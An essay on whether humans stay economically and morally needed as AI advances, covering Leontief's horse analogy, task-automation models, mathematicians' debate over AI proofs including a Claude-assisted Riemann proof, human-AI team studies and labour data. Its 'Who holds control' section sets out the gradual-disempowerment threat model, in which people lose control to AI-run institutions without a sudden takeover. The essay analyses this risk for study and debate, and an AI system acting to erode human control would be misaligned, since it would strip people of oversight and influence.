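The economist Wassily Leontief (1983) predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses did when farmers bought tractors. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and by 1960 the horse population had fallen by 85 per cent, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

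Horses had a comparative advantage too, since there was always some job at which they were least bad. But once a horse's work was worth less than its feed and stabling, its owner had no financial reason to keep it. In a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, Leontief wrote that displaced horses could not necessarily find other productive work, and that there was no general law by which displaced workers would either. He thought lower wages could postpone the replacement of workers, just as smaller rations of oats could postpone the replacement of horses.

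Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also showed how productivity statistics can mislead, by dividing a constant harvest by the number of horses and then by the number of tractors. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes with 100 horses and ten tractors, and later harvests the same amount with 20 horses and 50 tractors. The harvest per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 50, while the harvest per tractor falls from 100 tonnes to 20. These figures could suggest that horses were doing well, even though 80 of them had been replaced. Output per worker can mislead in the same way, because it rises whenever a firm replaces workers and keeps production steady.

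Leontief's warning looked right in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent after rising from one business cycle to the next, but the long-term rise ended there. That counts against his timing more than his reasoning, because the machines of 1982 couldn't do most of what people did. His comparison of workers to horses is also weaker because people, unlike horses, can own machines and live on the income from them. They can also vote for a share of that income, and Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource. Whether people can live without wages therefore depends on who owns the machines and who makes the laws.

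### Weak links

So far we have assumed that the machine is better than humans at everything. Real systems are better at some tasks than others, and a machine that excels at most steps of a process may be unable to do the rest. A **weak link** is an unautomated step that limits the output of the whole process.

If a task takes 100 hours and a machine does 95 hours of the work instantly, five hours remain, so the whole task gets at most 20 times faster. If the machine does its part 100 times faster instead, the whole task gets about 17 times faster. In both cases, people are still essential to the remaining 5 per cent of the work.

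For a whole economy, the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3, which means that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

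| Tasks automated without limit | Output if σ is 0.3 | If σ is 0.5 | If σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour (33%) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 95 per cent of the economy without limit would raise output by a factor of only 3.6. The factor is below 20 because the calculation assumes that displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, whereas someone freed from 95 hours of a 100-hour job can spend that time on the other five hours' work. The table also shows how much the result depends on the elasticity, which is uncertain, and Jones and Tonetti describe their results as preliminary.

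For example, Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Weak links protect workers only until machines can do those tasks too. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, workers' eventual share of income depends on whether the last few tasks are automated. If about 3 per cent of tasks can never be automated, workers eventually receive all the income, because machines are so plentiful that only human work is scarce. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5 per cent a year in the simulation. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes and the owners of machines receive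 all the income.

Economists would have little warning of which future was coming. In the version based on the history of American private business, the growth paths look the same for about 75 years. In a faster version, where machines across the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income also shrinks toward zero after full automation, but incomes don't become infinite, because he takes the growth of computing as given.

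Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. People could lose even these last essential tasks before machines do them better. If a machine rewired houses slightly worse than an electrician but at a hundredth of the price, many owners would accept the worse work.

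Mathematics may already have weak links of this kind. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Terence Tao expects delays in verifying AI-generated results, explaining and publishing them, and absorbing them into what mathematicians know. If a result once took ten months to prove and two months to check and explain, instant proofs would make the process at most six times faster. The mathematician Bryna Kra, quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), says machines are producing solutions faster than mathematicians can read them.

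### Whether people do more than solve problems

In 2026, mathematicians argued over the premise that the world needs people only for solving problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, told Quanta Magazine that AI would be "better than mathematicians at doing math within two years" (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026). He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries they would be preparing for a career that may not exist.

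Klainerman called this forecast irresponsible, partly because it was demoralising young researchers. He argues that it rests on a mistaken belief that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries of equations to explain which ones such formulas can solve. Klainerman says that mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas changed the whole of algebra. Even if machines proved every theorem, people would still have to decide which questions matter and find the concepts that make the answers illuminating.

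Klainerman makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The solution concerns a fluid under a specially designed external force, which the prize rules allow, but he thinks it teaches little about real fluids. He would rather know whether fluids behave smoothly from nearly all starting conditions. The claimed solution would not satisfy someone who wanted to understand fluids rather than merely have the problem solved.

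This describes mathematics well but doesn't fully answer Tsimerman. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports that he predicted in his Fields Medal lecture that AI would also propose conjectures and insightful definitions. If he is right, AI will also do the creative work that Klainerman reserves for people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November, after Klainerman wrote, supports the forecast about proofs. It doesn't settle whether AI will also propose conjectures, because a person posed this one in 1859.

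Klainerman gives reasons to doubt that machines will learn to choose problems. Developers train a model to raise a score, and he asks what score could have led a model to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He adds that training texts record finished ideas but not the thinking that led to them. But natural selection didn't reward our ancestors for discovering calculus either, and it still produced brains that could. A model can also surpass people without a record of their thinking, as AlphaZero did at chess by playing against itself.

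However, nobody has a rule for identifying fruitful questions that is as clear as AlphaZero's rule for winning. Developers could show a model only the mathematics of 1950 and reward it for picking the problems that later proved most influential. The model might learn good judgement, or only how to predict which topics become fashionable. METR found none of the evaluations that models designed for it in November useful, which suggests that current systems are still weak at this kind of work. This may change, so anyone whose argument relies on this finding should expect to check it again each year.

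A more durable argument is that the choice of goals belongs to people even if machines would choose well. A chef may know more about food than any customer, but the customer still orders the meal. Tao takes this position in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), urging mathematicians to decide for themselves where to use AI and to set the rules. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* includes the mathematician Po-Shen Loh's view that people must steer the machines towards human ends and will need frontier research skills to do so.

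Loh's condition is hard to meet because people keep such skills by doing research. If mathematicians left all the proofs to machines, their successors might be unable to judge what the machines produced. To meet the condition, people would have to keep solving problems as training even after no one needed their solutions, and universities would have to keep admitting the graduate students whom Tsimerman now turns away.

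Judging results is a separate job from choosing goals. Software can check every step of a formal proof, but Klainerman points out that someone still has to check that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant. A machine might find discrepancies faster than a person could, and it may guess what someone meant correctly nearly every time, but it can't be the final authority on what they meant.

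Responsibility is harder to hand over to a machine. Klainerman wants the researchers who direct an AI to answer for the work. A patient can sue a surgeon, and a medical board can take away the surgeon's licence, but neither penalty has much effect on a program. Somebody therefore has to be answerable, but may contribute very little to the work. An official who signs 500 of a machine's decisions an hour accepts the blame for them without reading them. A parliament could also stop requiring the signature, and the official's job would disappear without any change in what machines can do.

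Sometimes people want a person for reasons other than results. Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for the absence of a person. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a system that knew you perfectly, and never tired, could do everything the best therapists do, or deny a sick child better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". He treats cost as a separate question, and thinks people may keep working in hospitality, live performance and entertainment, because growth may not depend on this work and replacing them would be expensive. His argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for friendship, sport or live music, where the presence of a person is part of what people want. A machine can't be a human opponent, however much computing it uses, so such work breaks Restrepo's assumption that computers can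 do everything at some finite cost. His ceiling on wages wouldn't apply to it, and pay could rise as audiences grew richer. But audiences tend to concentrate on a few stars, so this might support only a small number of people.

A machine can't understand a theorem for you, however well it explains the proof, just as it can't get fit for you. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that human intellectual traditions would be worth keeping alive even if mathematics could continue without people, partly so that each generation can look after knowledge for the next. It is less certain that people will want to do this. Tsimerman wrote in May that many mathematicians enjoy the subject mainly for the problem solving, and many of them might give it up if that disappeared.

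### Who holds control

People could have good reasons to choose the goals and still lose the power to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden takeover. People influence the state and the economy openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to treat people tolerably well.

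As machines take over these roles, that reason weakens. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon cut off much of that revenue, so ministers have to listen to the strikers. If the revenue came from data centres instead, ministers could wait out the strike. Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the law, and the new laws could make those companies more powerful. At some point people might be unable to reverse the process.

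Competition could make people dispensable even if nobody wanted it. A firm whose managers check each of an AI's decisions may lose to one whose managers don't. Handing over control is sensible for each firm, but together the firms reach a result that most of their managers would have voted against. This can begin before machines surpass people at everything, once they are good enough and cheap enough to replace the people whose cooperation mattered.

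One objection is that influence doesn't always come from being useful. Pensioners have considerable political power in many democracies, although most no longer work, and shareholders control companies in which they do nothing. Law and ownership protect both groups, which shows that people can keep control for a long time even when their work is dispensable. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and shareholders rely on people in the courts and police to enforce their rights. No society has tested whether such protection survives when hardly anyone's cooperation is necessary.

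The objection does expose a gap in the original argument, because being better at solving a problem doesn't give anyone the right or the power to decide what happens. People would have to hand over that power or lose it, and they could still refuse to hand it over. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose it, but don't measure how likely that is. If they are right, a universal income is less secure than it looks, because people would depend on it most when they had the least economic power to defend it. People would be wise to establish their rights to it while employers and governments still need them.

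### Why moral worth doesn't follow from usefulness

A newborn baby and a person in a coma solve no problems for anyone, yet few people conclude that it doesn't matter what happens to them. If moral worth depended on ability, the world chess champion would have lost some of it when a computer beat him in a match in 1997, and an engineer would be worth more than her less talented brother. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas a person has dignity and so has no equivalent. The $0.20 price of the letter-writer's hour doesn't measure how much the letter-writer matters.

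The premise that the world needs people only to solve problems also leaves out whose problems they are. A disease is a problem because it harms someone. Machines could go on proving theorems and designing drugs in a world without people or other beings that can fare well or badly, but the results would benefit no one.

Some philosophers might reply that well-being is what matters, so machines capable of far more of it could matter more than we do. This is a serious question, but it concerns machines' capacity for happiness and suffering. A machine could be brilliant and feel nothing, so its success at solving problems isn't evidence that it matters at all, let alone more than a person.

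Moral worth doesn't guarantee good treatment, however. Horses could suffer as much after the tractor replaced them as before, but they had no say in whether their owners kept them or sent them to slaughter.

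## Evidence on what humans still contribute

Chess players fared much better than horses did after machines surpassed them. People kept competing with each other, and for some years a person working with a chess engine could still beat the engine alone.

### Chess after the engines

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult a computer. Online "freestyle" tournaments later admitted any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the programs towards the positions that needed deeper analysis. He concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than strength at chess.

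That advantage faded as the engines improved. No single event marks its end, but by the late 2010s a person who overruled a top engine was much more likely to make the move worse than to improve it. Correspondence chess is the best place to look for any remaining advantage, because its main federation lets players use engines and think about a move for days. Nearly all the games in its top events now end in draws. People may still add something, but rarely enough to win, because an opponent with the same engines can usually hold a draw against a slightly better player.

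Meanwhile, more people took up chess. Chess.com reported its 100 millionth member in December 2022, though many members play rarely or never. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, even though a program running on a phone could have beaten both players.

People are dispensable for finding good chess moves, but the best players can still earn a living because audiences want to watch people play. Someone who buys a translation or a blood test usually wants only the result, so chess can't show what will happen to translators or laboratory staff.

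### Teams of people and machines

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern in 106 other experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they expressed the differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

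| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 |

An effect of −0.23 places the average team at about the 41st percentile of the results achieved by the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. People who were good at the task seem to have known when to trust the AI, while those who were bad at it overruled the AI when it was right.

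The results for creating content are less certain, because they come from only about a tenth of the comparisons and the margin of error includes zero. Most of the experiments also predate today's chatbots. But if the pattern still holds, better AI will make losses more common, because it will outperform people at more tasks.

A team shouldn't have to do worse than its better member. In the example of the doctor and the drug dose, a properly weighted average is more accurate than the machine alone, even when the doctor is less accurate than the machine. The losses therefore probably come from how people combine the two answers, and a fixed rule might combine them better.

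Zöller and colleagues (2025) tested such rules in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They combined over 40,000 existing diagnoses by doctors, covering more than 2,000 written medical cases, with the answers of five language models. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. This is good evidence that doctors' knowledge still improved diagnoses. But the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and each case came with a clear written summary, which someone has to produce for a real patient.

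Kristina Lång's group at Lund University ran a much larger test with real patients, the MASAI trial, in which about 106,000 Swedish women had breast screening. In half of the trial, two radiologists read each scan, as is normal. In the other half, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk scans to only one radiologist. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain.

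The trial shows that a hospital can get results at least as good with much less of its radiologists' time. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the remaining 56 per cent of readings were necessary.

Working with machines can also reduce what people contribute. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Without the AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the drop. If the AI did cause it, the results of a later comparison between doctors and AI would partly reflect skill the doctors had lost by using the AI.

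### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics may now be at the stage that chess had reached in 2005. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It states that all of these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one straight line, which would limit how unevenly prime numbers can be spread. When Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

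Alpöge described the work in a four-page note on his website. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that the work lasted from 6 October to 16 November and that, by his account, he set the direction while Claude did much of the technical work. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to early reviewers, the central idea came from the Weil conjectures. The conjectures are statements about finite number systems that include a version of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians finished proving them in the 1970s. The plan was to apply the methods to ordinary whole numbers.

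Claude did more than fill in the details of this plan. The proof uses automorphic forms, which are highly symmetrical functions, and a chain of "theta lifts", which turn one such function into another. Alpöge said that he knew little about automorphic forms and that Claude came up with the key idea about the length of the chain. He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line."

Almost everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. That gives him a reason to praise the model, though as a mathematician he also has a reason to stress his own part. He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so Hindustan Times considers it unclear exactly who did what, but clear that Claude wasn't working autonomously.

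An earlier attempt hints at how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Anthropic reports that when Claude was previously asked to resolve the hypothesis, it found a new result about the zeta function but not a proof. Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the result, and Alpöge and a colleague then examined it. Claude's later success might be due to Alpöge's guidance, a better model or more computing. Anthropic could separate these by giving the November model the problem several times without guidance, using the same amount of computing, and then repeating the test with other number theorists guiding it.

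People might also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he said he had worked on for almost 12 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes it as a 900-page draft that he wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found it credible and without major gaps, but Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, mentions gaps in its logic. If the draft holds up, proving the Riemann hypothesis was not beyond human ability. Claude and Alpöge would still have been much faster, since they finished in six weeks.

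### What the computers checked

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The kernel, a small program that applies only the basic rules of logic, does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

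The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later, in a joint statement endorsed by two organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems on which the code relies. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces the statement, which refers to four criteria from a blog post of 12 November:

1. The code must state the hypothesis correctly. It uses Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
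2. The code must compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code must prove that statement rather than a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. The proof must be valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with their own proof that they can't accept a false one.

The criteria appeared eight days before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted them to make it pass, and few claims about superintelligence have had such a clear test.

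Computers did nearly all of the checking, but the first criterion depended on human judgement. James Maynard, a Fields Medallist at Oxford, was 98 or 99 per cent sure of the result before the statement appeared, but he advised care about that criterion. His caution was reasonable, because CzechCrunch reports that some Lean proofs OpenAI had published turned out to have problems of this kind.

The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate record of checks on the five main theorems in Alpöge's library. These include a version of the hypothesis generalised to Dirichlet L-functions, a larger family of functions, and all five rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Still broader versions of the hypothesis remain open.

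### A proof that people have yet to understand

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, "We just don't know what the proof is." Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all of it either. Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. As of December no journal had published a complete account that people can read, though the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation.

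Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge later said the page count many newspapers gave for Claude's explanation, more than 250,000, was a joke. He also accepted criticism of the Lean code and suggested that much of the code might be unnecessary. Datta reports that one team has already shortened it to about 76,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, the original would take about 85 years to read full-time, and the short version less than five months. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from Claude's untidy writing, which people or better models can fix.

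A footnote in Alpöge's note suggested a new proof of a theorem by Pierre Deligne that is closely related to the Weil conjectures, and an AI-generated account of the argument soon appeared online. Zhang (2026) rewrote the argument in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* because that account was "not well-polished", and treated only the simplest case because it shows the main ideas more clearly. Zhang contributed a judgment about what readers need to see, although a model that wrote better could take over that work.

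It is harder to tell whether Claude invented any new mathematics. In March, Terence Tao said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas that people had already considered. At first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". Maynard thinks it's too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory rather than existing technique.

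Klainerman claims that inventing concepts remains human work. The proof will seriously weaken that claim if it contains new concepts that came from Claude. The claim would survive if the new concepts came from Alpöge, or if the proof contains only familiar techniques, which would mean experts were wrong about what the problem required. The record of Alpöge's prompts is also worth having because it could help show who contributed any new concepts.

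### What mathematicians do with the machines

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), an ordinary research paper, gives a clearer account of who did what. AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work. The author chose the questions, selected which results to keep, edited the main text and checked the most important formal definitions. This supports the view that people still choose the problems, but it can't show that they have to, because the author designed the workflow that way.

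AI is quickly taking over some of the work still left to humans. In 2024, Buzzard, a leading expert, began writing out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which he expected to take years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the task in eleven days, with about 14 million lines of code. Since people already understood the proof, this tested Claude's ability to translate a proof rather than discover one.

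The speed also creates new work for people. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that recent formal proofs are too large for any one person to read and check in full, and that producing a proof doesn't by itself give mathematicians something they can trust and reuse. Someone has to establish what the code formalises and keep it working as Lean changes, so for now these tasks are weak links.

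### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

People contributed less to OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, at least by the company's account. The question is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 100 agents first worked for 50 hours on a related but easier set of equations. Roughly 10,000 agents then spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

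If every agent ran throughout, the main stage alone used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. OpenAI's staff chose which problem to work on, started with the easier one and supplied the computing. They began after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related problem, so people outside the company may have influenced the choice of problem without contributing to the proof.

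The status of the result is less clear than that of the Riemann proof. A Quanta Magazine headline called the problem solved on the day of the announcement, while International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed on 20 November to have proved a stronger result, which doesn't need the external force used in OpenAI's proof. They released an unfinished document because they feared that someone else would publish first, and the document had no official recognition at that point.

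A committee of people still controls the Clay Mathematics Institute's prizes and decides what counts as a solution, even if machines find the proofs. The institute offers $1 million for each problem, but only after publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money for Navier–Stokes. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the Riemann prize to Alpöge, and its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it wrote its rules "in a pre-AI era."

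Both cases show that a machine can supply ideas that experts lacked, but not that mathematicians can no longer earn a living, because universities pay them to teach and explain as well as to prove theorems.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll data provide more direct evidence about earning a living. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare jobs that AI could affect most, such as software development and customer service, with jobs it could affect least. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed jobs. Older workers in the most exposed jobs saw no such fall. In an August 2026 update, the researchers put young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found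 no widespread displacement.

A gap of 19 per cent doesn't measure how many jobs disappeared. It would appear if employment in the exposed jobs fell by 19 per cent while employment elsewhere stayed constant, or if exposed employment fell by 11 per cent while employment elsewhere grew by 10 per cent. Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers compared workers within the same firms to reduce this problem, but a firm that wants to save money may stop hiring junior programmers before junior accountants for reasons unrelated to AI.

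Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found no comparable effect in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. AI chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the results ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time.

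The two studies can both be right. The Danish data end in 2024, before companies had agents that could carry out long tasks, and an average across all workers can hide a fall among the youngest. Employers may also keep their current staff and hire fewer beginners. Repeating the Danish study with 2026 data and separate results for new graduates would show whether the difference comes from the date, the country or the age of the workers.

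The American figures give reason to worry about young people's job prospects, but they don't show that machines do the work better. Firms still need experienced staff, and a firm that replaces beginners to save money may later have too few of them.

### Every task or every occupation

AI researchers give very different dates for full automation depending on how they are asked. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts put two questions to 2,778 of them, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers. The first question, repeated from the 2022 survey, was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The second was the same question about every occupation.

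| What machines could do better and more cheaply | 10 per cent chance | 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The median forecast for when machines will be able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the median for every task. These forecasts are inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption, and respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself. If respondents followed the instructions, slow adoption by employers and protective laws can't explain the gap.

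The researchers also assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the questions rather than the people who answered them. The occupation question may have drawn later dates because it followed questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and one that asked respondents to name a job machines would automate late. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may give a later date than someone who has considered "tasks" in general. Respondents may also have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks, because a surgeon has to coordinate them and deal with whatever goes wrong.

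Wording in this broad sense probably explains nearly the whole gap, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know which feature of it is responsible. The gap also appeared in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which produced medians of 45 and 122 years from then. These forecasts concern only what machines could do, so they are little evidence of whether people will hold control or earn a living. The answers also predate the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed many researchers' minds.

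A future survey could ask the same researchers both questions and point out the conflict to anyone who gives a later date for occupations. If most of them then changed 2116 to an earlier date, the occupation question would have misled them, but if they changed 2047 to a later one, the 2047 date would have been the mistake.
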